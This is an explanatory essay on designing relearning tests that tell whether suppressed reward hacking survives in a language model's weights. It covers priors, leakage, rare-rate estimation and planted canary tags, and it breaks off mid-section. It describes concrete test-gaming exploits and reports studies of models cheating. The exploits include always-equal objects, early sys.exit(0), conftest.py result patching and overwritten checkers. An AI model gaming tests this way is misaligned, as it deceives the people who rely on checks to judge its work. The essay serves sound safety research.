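# Separating restored idiosyncrasies from base-model priors and data leakage in relearning tests

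## What a recovery test claims, and three ways a detail can come back

A recovery test is an experiment on a language model that learned an unwanted behaviour and then went through further training meant to stop it. The experimenter briefly retrains the model on examples of the behaviour that omit certain details, then checks whether those details appear in what the model writes. A missing detail can return because the behaviour never left the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), because any similar model would have produced the detail, or because something in the retraining supplied it. When details return, people often conclude that the first explanation is correct.

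### Reward hacking, suppression and relearning

Developers train many language models by reward. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking is getting a high training reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely enough for a program to apply the definition. The models receive an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and they can edit both. An attempt counts as reward hacking when it passes the check without solving the original puzzle.

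An exploit is a specific way of reward hacking. In the puzzle setting, one exploit is to rewrite the check so that it always passes, and another is to change the target number to an easier one. Commercial models use exploits too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that contained shortcuts, and recorded exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across the models.

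Suppression is training meant to stop a learned behaviour, whether or not it removes the behaviour from the weights. A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still encode it. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes small models built to hide facts (invented people's birth cities) in an unchanged lower part of the network. These models passed every behavioural test of forgetting.

Relearning is a short further training run on examples of the suppressed behaviour or on data related to it, sometimes only distantly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), another study of facts, found that forgotten keywords came back more readily after training on harmless text with similar sentence structure than after training on text about the same topic.

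Suppressed behaviours often return quickly, but speed alone does not show that the model remembers them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the closest result on reward hacking itself. They trained a coding model against a flawed set of tests until it cheated on about 40% of attempts, then switched to complete tests, and cheating fell to 3%. After 80 training steps on the complete tests, they restored the flawed ones. Cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that level the first time.

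The comparison is confounded because the model at its original starting point had never cheated, but it had also never had some 260 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems, and that practice alone might speed up later learning of any kind. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes the general objection that, without a reliable baseline, a count of relearning steps does not show whether information was hidden or gone. Beigi and colleagues also found that the model's ability to explain the exploits under direct questioning barely fell during the honest training, which makes it likely that something survived but does not show what.

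A more tightly controlled experiment on behaviour supports the same conclusion, though it didn't test reward hacking. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmful advice, retrained them on good advice until their rate of bad answers matched the original model's, and then showed them the harmful advice again. The longer the first round of training had lasted, the faster the bad answers returned. Since the models' rates matched before they were shown the harmful advice again, the difference must come from their training history. But the first round may have left behind just a general readiness to give bad advice.

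The relearning data also quickly teach the behaviour from scratch. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studied backdoors, which are behaviours triggered by a hidden phrase. After one pass through the relearning examples, the behaviour had returned in most of the suppressed models but had not yet appeared in a base model that had never had the backdoor. After a second pass, the base model had it too, so an evaluator who tested only then would have found no difference between remembering and learning afresh.

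Any model trained on relearning examples that show cheating may learn to cheat, so people look for details that the examples leave out. If the model also regains a peculiarity of its old cheating that no example contained, the new data do not obviously account for it, and explaining it seems to require that the model kept some memory of the old behavior.

### An invented example

Suppose a coding model has learned to pass tests by returning an object that compares as equal to everything. A test typically compares the program's answer with the correct one, and in Python an object can define its own rule for that comparison. If the rule always returns true, the test passes whatever the correct answer is.

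When this model cheats, it names the class (a template for objects) AlwaysEqual. The name is a natural habit, a detail of style or method that a model developed without anyone planting it. The model also adds a comment reading "shim 7Q4" above the class. That tag is a planted signature, an arbitrary detail trained into the model together with the behaviour. The experimenter drew it at random and put it into the training examples that taught the cheating.

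The experimenter then suppresses the behavior, and the model stops cheating. Next, the experimenter retrains it on a few examples of the equality trick that use other class names and have no tagged comment. The details that appear during relearning form the relearning set, and those kept back for testing form the held-out set. Here, the name AlwaysEqual and the tag are held out. The model starts cheating again, and both the name and the tag come back.

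### Survival, prior and leakage

Survival is the explanation that a detail returned because a trace of the original learning remained in the weights. On this explanation, suppression only hid the habit of writing "shim 7Q4", and relearning uncovered it.

The second explanation is the base model's prior. Before reward-hacking training begins, pretraining has already given a language model strong tendencies in how it writes code. AlwaysEqual is a natural name for an object that always equals, and the coding model of Beigi and colleagues used the word in its reasoning about the same exploit. A model that retained nothing from its earlier cheating might well use the name again. The prior rate is how often a model never trained on the behaviour shows the detail.

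Leakage is any route by which the relearning data, the test prompts or the experimenter's choices supply the detail under test. The most obvious case would be a stray "7Q4" left in a relearning example, but other leaks are harder to notice. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on some questions from a set about fictitious authors and tested it on others. The model had been released before the questions existed, and each question concerned separate invented facts, so training on some should not have helped with the others. Accuracy on the unseen questions still rose significantly, presumably because the questions shared patterns that gave answers away. If the model had once known those facts and then "forgotten" them, the same rise would have looked like recovered memory.

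The experimenter can distinguish the three explanations by giving the same relearning to a never-trained model. This comparison model has the same starting weights and later training, but not the training that taught the behaviour. For each explanation, the table shows the pattern to expect if it alone applies, measured by how often the detail appears among answers that use the exploit.

| Explanation | Never-trained model, asked to write the exploit before relearning | Never-trained model after the same relearning | Suppressed model after relearning |
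|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Rarely or never | Rarely or never | Often |
| Base model's prior | Often | Often | About equally often |
| Leakage through data or prompts | Rarely or never | Often | About equally often |

In real cases, a detail will come back for more than one of these reasons. A class name with a prior rate of 30% might return at 60%, half of that from the prior and half from a surviving trace, so the evidence is the difference between the two models' rates. The comparison can also fail to detect a leak through the experimenter's choices. Someone who inspects a hundred habits after the test and reports the three that returned most strikingly will find some that favour the suppressed model by luck.

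### When only the disposition survives

One awkward case falls in between. Suppression might erase every specific of the old cheating but leave a general disposition to cheat. Relearning would then revive the disposition, and the base model's priors would determine how the model cheats on the tests, including its use of the name AlwaysEqual.

The raw counts would then be misleading. Suppose the suppressed model cheats on 80% of tasks after relearning and the never-trained model on 20%, and each uses the name AlwaysEqual in 60% of its cheating answers. The name would appear on 48% of tasks in the suppressed model and 12% in the never-trained one. That fourfold gap could be mistaken for evidence that the suppressed model remembers the name, but it disappears when only cheating answers are counted. The tag "7Q4" would appear in neither model, because a general tendency to cheat wouldn't produce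 that particular string.

This case is realistic, because models do carry over a disposition to cheat without the specific technique they learned. The models of Khalifa and colleagues learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle mostly by overwriting the check. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, they cheated by writing the visible tests' expected answers straight into the code. One model did so in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 4% before any of this training. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports that two models trained on examples of some exploits found about 35% of the exploits in a test set of 13 new types when prompted to look for them. An exploit missing from the relearning data can therefore appear even if the model has no memory of it.

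Specific details can also carry over from training data. In the puzzle setting, a model whose early training data included about 1.2% cheating examples later cheated almost exclusively by overwriting the check, as those examples had. A model that discovered cheating through reward alone always changed the target number. The two models also differed in size, which confounds the comparison, but it suggests that demonstrations can shape how a model cheats as well as its tendency to cheat.

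Whether a leftover disposition means that suppression failed depends on what the suppression was supposed to achieve. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) counts a behaviour as unlearned when the model predicts examples of it no better than a model that never trained on any instance. A model with a surviving disposition would probably fail that standard, but the return of the class name would not prove that it had.

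### What it would mean for a detail to be gone

Deeb and Roger offer a formal target, which they wrote for facts. Let *Y* be the answer to some question, θ the weights after the original training, and *U* the suppression procedure, so that *U*(θ) stands for the weights after suppression. The information about *Y* is removed if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information. Mutual information measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the first is no help at all in guessing the second.

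Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. They imagine running all of training and suppression in a world where the year was 1949. If suppression really removes the fact, the final weights may still differ between the two worlds through the ordinary randomness of training, but nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world they came from.

The tag fits this definition well. If tags consist of a digit, a letter and a digit, there are 10 × 26 × 10 = 2,600 of them, and a uniformly random draw has about 11.3 bits of uncertainty. Full removal means that someone with the suppressed weights and unlimited skill and time would have only a 1 in 2,600 chance of guessing the tag. If the weights determine the tag completely, the mutual information is all 11.3 bits.

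Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, and AlwaysEqual does not meet that condition. Even if the original model had called its class EqualsAnything, the suppressed and relearned model might have written AlwaysEqual. The name would then not be evidence of what the original model had learned.

The formula also shows how leakage can distort the result. The definition concerns the weights after suppression, but a recovery test measures the weights after relearning, so any information about *Y* that enters in between looks as if it had been there all along. Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others. They therefore require that the retraining not raise accuracy on the held-out facts in a model that had learned neither group.

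Failure to recover a detail is weaker evidence than recovery. Deeb and Roger note that if suppression hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Other methods may not settle whether a detail was removed or only hidden. In *Compared to What?*, relearning and direct readings of the network's internal activity led to opposite conclusions about the same models.

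Most direct evidence on recovery tests comes from unlearning facts, such as dates, birthdays and details of invented authors. Facts are convenient because experimenters can make up as many independent ones as they need. Skills are harder to test, and Deeb and Roger say their method does not extend to a capability such as coding, because its parts are too hard to separate. Planting a signature partly avoids this problem by attaching a fact-like detail to a behaviour. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the whole design to reward hacking, with a random signature, held-out details and a never-trained model. Beigi and colleagues come closest, but they planted no arbitrary detail and trained no matching model that had never cheated.

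## Measuring how often an untaught model already shows the detail

The experimenter doesn't know the prior rate of a natural habit, such as naming a class AlwaysEqual, and has to estimate it by sampling answers from an untaught model. That model may cheat so rarely that thousands of samples contain only a handful of useful answers.

### The rate that a recovery claim needs

Let *E* mean that an answer uses the exploit, and *D* that it shows the detail. The experimenter can count how often the exploit occurs, *P*(*E*), how often the detail occurs, *P*(*D*), and how often the detail occurs among answers that use the exploit, *P*(*D* | *E*). If the detail appears only inside the exploit, as this class name almost always would, then

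*P*(*D*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*D* | *E*).

Relearning raises *P*(*E*) on purpose and *P*(*D*) with it, so a claim of recovery needs the conditional rate, *P*(*D* | *E*).

Suppose a model that was never trained to use the equality trick makes 10,000 attempts at coding tasks. It uses the trick in 20 of them, and in 18 of those 20 it names the class AlwaysEqual. The name appears in only 0.18% of all attempts, but in 90% of those that use the trick. The experimenter then trains the model on examples of the trick with other class names, until it cheats that way on 80% of attempts. If its naming habits stay the same, AlwaysEqual will appear in 72% of attempts, 400 times as often as before, even though the model had no earlier training in the trick to restore.

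The denominator should be the answers that use the exploit the detail belongs to, rather than all cheating answers. An answer that cheats by ending the program early doesn't need a class that equals everything. If relearning shifts the model from early exits towards the equality trick, the name will become more common among its cheating answers even though the model names its classes exactly as it did before.

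The easiest way to collect such answers is to ask for them. The experimenter gives the untaught model a few hundred coding tasks and tells it to pass the tests by returning an object that satisfies any comparison. Asking for "an always-equal object" would reveal the name, so the request should describe only the mechanism, preferably in several wordings. Requested cheating may also look different from spontaneous cheating, so if any spontaneous cases turn up, the experimenter can check whether the names in them are similar.

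### Why untaught models cheat in similar ways

Some exploits recur across experiments on reward hacking. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced an Anthropic experiment from 2025 with openly available models. Like Anthropic, they made their coding tasks vulnerable to three exploits:

- AlwaysEqual, the equality trick of the invented example.
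- sys.exit(0), a command that ends the program before any test runs, with the code that signals success.
- conftest.py, a file that a common Python testing tool loads automatically. The model writes code into it that changes the reported results to "passed".

The researchers call the exploit itself AlwaysEqual, so any model whose pretraining data include write-ups of these experiments has already been trained on that name. That makes the name a poor choice of detail for a recovery test.

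Golechha and colleagues trained models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the three exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the models without this training. On the coding tasks, with no description of the exploits in the prompt, the original models never cheated and the document-trained ones did so very rarely. A model can know an exploit without being inclined to use it, so the rate at which it mentions the exploit can't be used to estimate either *P*(*E*) or *P*(*D* | *E*).

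In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking as something Claude often does but contained no examples of it. On tasks written to tempt a model into gaming its instructions, one model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. In a Haiku model, attempts to overwrite a programming exercise's tests rose from 0.02% to 0.09%. More realistic training afterwards brought those attempts back to zero or close to it. The prior rate can therefore change at any stage of training, which is one reason to give the never-trained model the same later training as the suppressed one.

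The environment also limits how a model can cheat. In the EleutherAI library of coding problems, each flawed checker accepts only one type of exploit. One checker skips every test if it finds the phrase BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK in the submitted code, so every successful exploit of it contains that phrase, whichever model wrote the code. The phrase's conditional rate is therefore 100% by construction, and its return after relearning is not evidence that the model remembered it. Part of the equality trick is also fixed, because Python requires the comparison method to be called `__eq__`. Only details the model is free to choose, such as the class name, can help distinguish survival from the prior.

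Prompts narrow the choice further. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved exercises from the programming site LeetCode and could pass by redefining the function that tested its code. The prompt named that function, run_tests(), so an answer that defines run_tests() has copied the name from the prompt. To guard against simple memorization, the experimenters switched among ten similar names when they evaluated the model.

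Different models often learn the same trick when given the same opportunity. One form that Qwen3-4B learned was to print the test values instead of checking them. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which come from two other companies, a similar opportunity on LeetCode problems, and both models settled on replacing the checks with print statements. A suppressed model that went back to print statements would be doing what these models learned through reward alone.

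Models also converge on harmless choices. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers in 96 categories. They chose "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the runner-up. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. So an unusual class name can still be one that many models share.

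The evidence for longer texts is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity score means little without knowing how alike two answers would be anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the original study's threshold of 0.8, merely because they responded to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for this. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. None of these studies looked at names in code that cheats, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a distinctive-looking habit belongs to one model.

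### How reward training amplifies an existing habit

A habit can be uncommon in the model before reward training and nearly universal afterwards. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small models pretrained from scratch on mathematics data in several recognizable formats. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers regardless of format, but the models still rapidly converged on a single format from pretraining. A model pretrained on just one of the datasets became more uniform even in the quotation marks it used around each function's docstring.

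The format a model ended up using was not always the one it used most at the start. In one run, the model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, but switched to the second within one pass through the training problems. When the researchers doubled the first format's share of the pretraining data, the starting proportions barely changed, but the model ended up using the first format. A larger model moved towards plain-language solutions, while a smaller one with the same pretraining data moved towards code.

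That experiment used small models doing mathematics, and nobody has repeated it with reward hacking. If exploits behave the same way, a conditional rate measured before relearning may be far too low a benchmark. Suppose the never-trained model writes AlwaysEqual in 28% of its exploits at the start, and the suppressed model writes it in 95% after relearning by reward. The same reward training might have taken the never-trained model to 95% too, so the difference doesn't establish that a trace survived. The experimenter also needs to measure the never-trained model's conditional rate after the same relearning.

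In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied initially rare behaviour by rewarding models only for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.52% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and never did afterwards. An all-or-nothing reward can reinforce a behaviour only if the model produces it during training.

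A natural habit that arose while a model was learning to cheat from a pass-or-fail reward must have come from the model's own samples, so its prior rate was probably not zero. Two other papers support this. *Select and Improve* (2026) traces amplification in controlled experiments to selection among strategies the model already had, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that models before reinforcement learning often solve as many problems as the trained ones given enough attempts. But there are exceptions. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near matches, Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. A detail can also come from demonstrations, in which case the model may never have produced it before.

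### Starting points differ between models

Published starting rates of reward hacking vary widely and often measure different things. In the LeetCode environment of *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of cases before training and cheated in about 79% afterwards. The test set had 113 problems with ten samples each. If the 0.09% comes from that set, it is one response in 1,130, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.5%.

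In Wu and Tang's experiments, by contrast, a large fraction of the models' answers tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, although most attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. Versions trained on the same problems without access to the tests cheated in 2.5% of cases (Phi-4-mini) and 1.9% (Llama-3.2-3B) when later given access. These versions are the more useful comparison for a recovery test because they had been rewarded for programming but had never been able to earn reward by cheating.

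*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B scored 20.9 out of 100 on 150 tasks that a model could game, before any training on reward hacking. After training on a mixture that included 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, it scored 63.5. These scores are averages of a judge's marks, so they can't be converted into rates. An average of 20.9 could mean that a fifth of the answers were blatant exploits, or that nearly all of them cut corners slightly. Comparing it with the 0.09% for Qwen3-4B therefore doesn't show which model cheats more.

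The prior rate also depends on the prompt's instructions. EleutherAI found that, after training on some exploits, Qwen models became much more likely to use others only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated more with or without such a request. A prior rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured on, so using one from another model family would be a mistake.

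### Counting rare exploits

Another EleutherAI study, from 2026, shows how hard it is to measure a low rate. The researchers wrote roughly 1,200 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit, each with a hint explaining how to cheat. An answer counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a secure one. They trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) during training. From the early checkpoints, they sampled 64 answers to each test problem.

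At the first checkpoint, when the model had barely begun training, the measured exploit rate was 0.00029. EleutherAI uses this rate as the ground truth for judging other estimates, but it is based on two successes in about 10,000 attempts, which is compatible with any true rate between roughly 0.00002 and 0.0007. The model had also just read hints on how to cheat, so its unprompted rate would presumably be lower.

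Four of the exploit types did not appear at all until checkpoint 25 or later. In one of them, the model has to inspect the running program's memory for the expected answers. A count of zero still says something about the rate. If *n* independent answers contain no case, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For *n* above about 30, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. EleutherAI's analysis of these four types covers 62 problems. Sampling 64 answers to each would make 3,968 attempts, and zero successes would put the upper bound at about 0.00076. That is higher than the rate of 0.00029 measured for all types together, so the data are not enough to conclude that the four types were rarer than the others at the start.

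The bound assumes independent answers. Sixty-four answers to one problem are likely to resemble each other, which would make the effective sample smaller than the number of answers. Using more problems with fewer answers each would give a better estimate from the same total number of answers.

For a conditional rate, *n* counts only the answers that use the exploit. Suppose 10,000 attempts contain two uses of the equality trick, and neither has a class called AlwaysEqual. The formula then gives an upper bound of 78%, which barely constrains the rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 exploits, none of them containing a class with that name. At 0.00029 exploits per attempt, collecting 300 spontaneous exploits would take about a million attempts.

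### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a rare event without waiting for it. The experimenter samples under conditions that make the event common, then gives each case a smaller weight to correct for the help. EleutherAI supplied the first words of the model's reasoning, chosen to lead towards cheating, and let the model continue. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model itself would begin with the words *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the source of the openings produces them. For *m* attempts at one problem, the estimate is

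(1/*m*) × Σ *E*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *q*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if attempt *i* ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. If every opening is a thousand times likelier under the source than under the model, and 40 of 100 attempts end in an exploit, the estimated natural rate is 0.4/1,000, or 0.0004.

The openings came from a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b that the researchers had trained to write exploits without reasoning. When they let this copy reason again, its reasoning led towards cheating but still read like the original model's. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy produced exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for five-word openings written by a Claude model. EleutherAI then compared the weighted estimates with direct counts.

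| Checkpoint | Rate from direct counts | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00029 | 0.000000003 |
| 6 | 0.0030 | 0.00005 |
| 15 | 0.0045 | 0.00000005 |
| 25 | 0.011 | 0.00031 |
| 44 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| 76 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude through checkpoint 15. By checkpoint 76 the estimate exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how unstable the weights were. The method is correct on average if the source can produce every opening that the model can, but a finite sample may miss the openings that matter most. Here it missed accidental exploits. EleutherAI examined four exploits at checkpoint 6, and three contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model had been trying to solve the problem and happened to write code that fooled the checker.

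An experimenter could apply the same weights to the conditional rate, dividing the weighted count of exploits that show the detail by the weighted count of all exploits. A typical early checkpoint has between one and ten successes, so a single heavily weighted answer could determine the result. The result is probably also biased, because a model whose reasoning opens with a plan to make everything compare as equal seems more likely to choose the name AlwaysEqual than one that wrote a faulty comparison by accident.

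The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types whose rate later passed 10% from those that stayed below it. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy task because most of the negative cases came from models never trained on exploits.

The study is inconsistent about whether the main model trained on the training exploits or on the test split of 611 problems. The test split fits the reported figures better. EleutherAI reports roughly 1.9 passes through the data by the last checkpoint, which came after 282 steps of four examples each. That makes 1.85 passes through the test split but 1.67 through the 674 problems in the training split. The choice of split hardly affects the rate at the first checkpoint, after a single step, but it matters for the four exploit types that appeared late. If the model was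 training on those types, their appearance does not show that it had generalized from other exploits, or that an untaught model would ever have found them.

### Habits that someone notices afterwards

So far we have assumed that the experimenter knows which detail to count before reading the relearned model's answers. In practice, people often read the answers first and then pick out the habits that match the old model's, and some striking matches will occur by chance.

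If 100 unrelated habits each have a conditional rate of 30% in both the suppressed model and the never-trained one, and we examine 20 exploits from each model, chance alone will give the observed difference for a single habit a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The largest of the 100 differences in favour of the suppressed model will typically be about 36 points. A habit at 50% in the suppressed model and 14% in the never-trained one would look like good evidence of survival if it were reported by itself, although the true rates are identical.

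Schaeffer and colleagues found what may be a case of this in research on similarity between models. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is that models asked for a metaphor about time keep comparing it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any answers, and time turned out to be the least varied of them by the original paper's measure of similarity within a model. The tendency was real, since a river appeared in about 80% of their answers about time, but the topic was unusually favourable for finding similar answers.

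The remedy is to choose the habits from one sample and test for them on another. The experimenter reads exploits that the original model wrote before suppression, lists its habits, and writes an exact rule for recognizing each one, including whether always_equal counts as a match for AlwaysEqual. The experimenter makes this list without using the relearned model's answers, does not change it afterward, and runs the test on new tasks.

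The prior rate should also be measured on a fresh sample, separate from the one used to choose the habits. Suppose 40 habits each have a 5% chance of appearing in any given exploit by the never-trained model, and the first batch contains 30 exploits. About nine of the habits will be missing from that batch by luck. Someone who keeps only those nine and reports their prior rate as zero will understate it, since the habits will appear in about 5% of exploits in a second batch.

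### Searching the pretraining data

For some models, the experimenter can also search the training data for the detail. Golechha and colleagues chose the Olmo 3 models partly because their developers have published the whole training process, and anyone can search the published text for the string AlwaysEqual. This is impossible for many other models. Zhao and colleagues note that the makers of the popular Qwen models have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code data used in pretraining.

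Finding the name shows that the model could have learned it before any reward hacking, but the number of hits doesn't give a prior rate. Parikh compared the models' favourite answers with word frequencies in large collections of text. Only 14 of 96 categories had a favourite that was also the most frequent of the words the models offered. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. If the models had chosen words in proportion to frequency, the favourites would have made up 12% of the answers on average, but they made up 63%.

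A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. The text may contain the idea under another spelling. Python's testing utilities, for example, include an object called ALWAYS_EQ that compares as equal to anything, and an exact search for AlwaysEqual would miss it. A model can also form a name it has never seen, because Python programmers usually name classes by joining capitalized descriptive words. Or the model may have learned the name in later training, from instruction data or another model's answers, which a search of the pretraining text doesn't cover. Asking the never-trained model for 300 examples of the exploit and counting the class names measures directly how often it uses the name, and this works even when the training data are secret.

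## Planting a signature chosen at random

Estimating the prior rate of a natural habit takes hundreds of exploits, and the estimate applies only to one model and prompt. An experimenter who controls the original training can avoid most of this work by adding a detail chosen at random from a pool of equally suitable ones. The base model may produce some of these details more often than others, but those rates cannot depend on a random choice made after pretraining.

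### The procedure

In the invented example, the coding model writes the tag "shim 7Q4" above its cheating class. An experimenter can produce and use a tag like this in six steps.

1. Build a pool of interchangeable candidates. They should share a form, such as digit, letter, digit, and have the same length in characters and in tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). A string that splits into more tokens tends to get a lower probability whether or not the model has seen it.
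2. Strike out candidates that the base model favours or that occur in public text. "4X4" is a kind of vehicle, and "1E9" means a billion in many programming languages. To find less obvious cases, compute the base model's probability for every candidate in the place where the tag will go, and search public code. Fix the rule for striking out before the draw.
3. Draw one candidate with an external random generator, giving each the same chance. Don't ask a language model to choose. Models tend to share favourites, as Parikh found, so a tag that one model suggests may well be one that its relatives favour.
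4. Train the tag in with the exploit. It goes into every example that teaches the equality trick and into no example of honest code.
5. Confirm that the model shows it. Before suppression, the model should write the tag in nearly all of its equality-trick answers and almost nowhere else. If it learned the trick without the tag, there is nothing to recover.
6. Keep the tag out of the relearning data and the test prompts.

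### Why the draw defeats the prior but not leakage

Suppose that 64 candidates remain after screening, and that a never-trained model writes candidate *i* in a fraction *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of its exploits. An exploit carries at most one tag, so these fractions add up to at most 1. Since every candidate is equally likely to be drawn, the expected prior rate of the drawn tag is

(1/64) × (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>64</sub>) ≤ 1/64,

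or about 1.6%. This holds even if the model puts one particular tag on 90% of its exploits, because the draw picks that tag only once in 64 times. The experimenter doesn't need to know which candidates the model favours.

A similar bound applies when the experimenter ranks the *N* candidates by the probability that the model assigns them. If the model is independent of the draw, the drawn candidate ranks in the top *k* with probability at most *k*/*N*, because in any fixed model at most *k* candidates hold those places and the draw picks each of them with probability 1/*N*. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for data owners who want to show that a company trained on their text.

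If suppression removed the tag completely, in Deeb and Roger's sense, the suppressed weights contain no information about which candidate the experimenter drew, and relearning on data unrelated to the tag cannot add any. The relearned model is then independent of the draw, so the tag has at most a 1 in 64 chance of ranking first. If it ranks first, either this happened by chance, a trace of the tag survived suppression, or information about the tag entered the model afterward.

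Choosing the signature at random does not rule out data leakage. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary J.K. Rowling who picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because their publication led to reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that use the name, and the training data includes those pages.

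A recovery test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the experimenter makes relearning examples by deleting the comments from the original model's cheating answers, but one answer also has the tag in a variable name, shim_7Q4. Relearning would then teach the tag to a model that had never seen it. Drawing the tag from a larger pool or with a better random generator would not help, because the examples would leak whichever tag the experimenter drew.

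The bound holds even for a carelessly built pool that still contains "4X4", but matching and screening make the test more sensitive. A model with a strong prior toward "4X4" might still rank it first even though its weights contain a trace of "7Q4", and the experimenter would miss the trace.

### Canaries and exposure

The method comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether text-completion models memorize rare private details such as credit card numbers. They inserted canaries, sentences with a fixed format and a randomly drawn part, into the training data. One was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the billion possible numbers, and the inserted one ranked first.

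"The Secret Sharer" compares the planted canary only with other strings of the same format because raw probability is misleading. It points out that any decent English model will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

To express the rank in bits, they defined

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(pool size) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank).

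In a pool of 64 tags, a tag that ranks first has the maximum exposure, log<sub>2</sub>(64) − log<sub>2</sub>(1) = 6 bits. A tag that ranks 32nd has an exposure of log<sub>2</sub>(64) − log<sub>2</sub>(32) = 1 bit.

A model with no memory of the tag typically has an exposure of one bit, since a random draw lands near the middle of the ranking. Using zero as the baseline would therefore make almost every model appear to remember the tag. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates the baselines for random guessing as a median of 1 and, in a large pool, a mean of about 1.44. For 64 candidates, the mean is about 1.38.

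Exposure can detect a trace that counting misses. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, the model ranked the canary first out of a billion, but its most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the canary began with 2. Letting the model write freely would probably not have revealed the number.

A recovery test can use the same idea. The experimenter gives the relearned model an equality-trick answer that stops after the word "shim" and ranks the 64 possible continuations. This works even if the relearning examples, which have no tagged comments, have taught the model to leave the comment out. The word "shim" doesn't reveal the tag because all 64 candidates follow it. But if a tag ranks first and never appears in the model's own answers, it has not returned in the ordinary sense, so the experimenter should report both the exposure and how often the model writes the tag.

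### Getting a model to learn the tag

Two canary studies from 2026 bear on the fourth and fifth steps. Both concern memorized strings rather than cheating.

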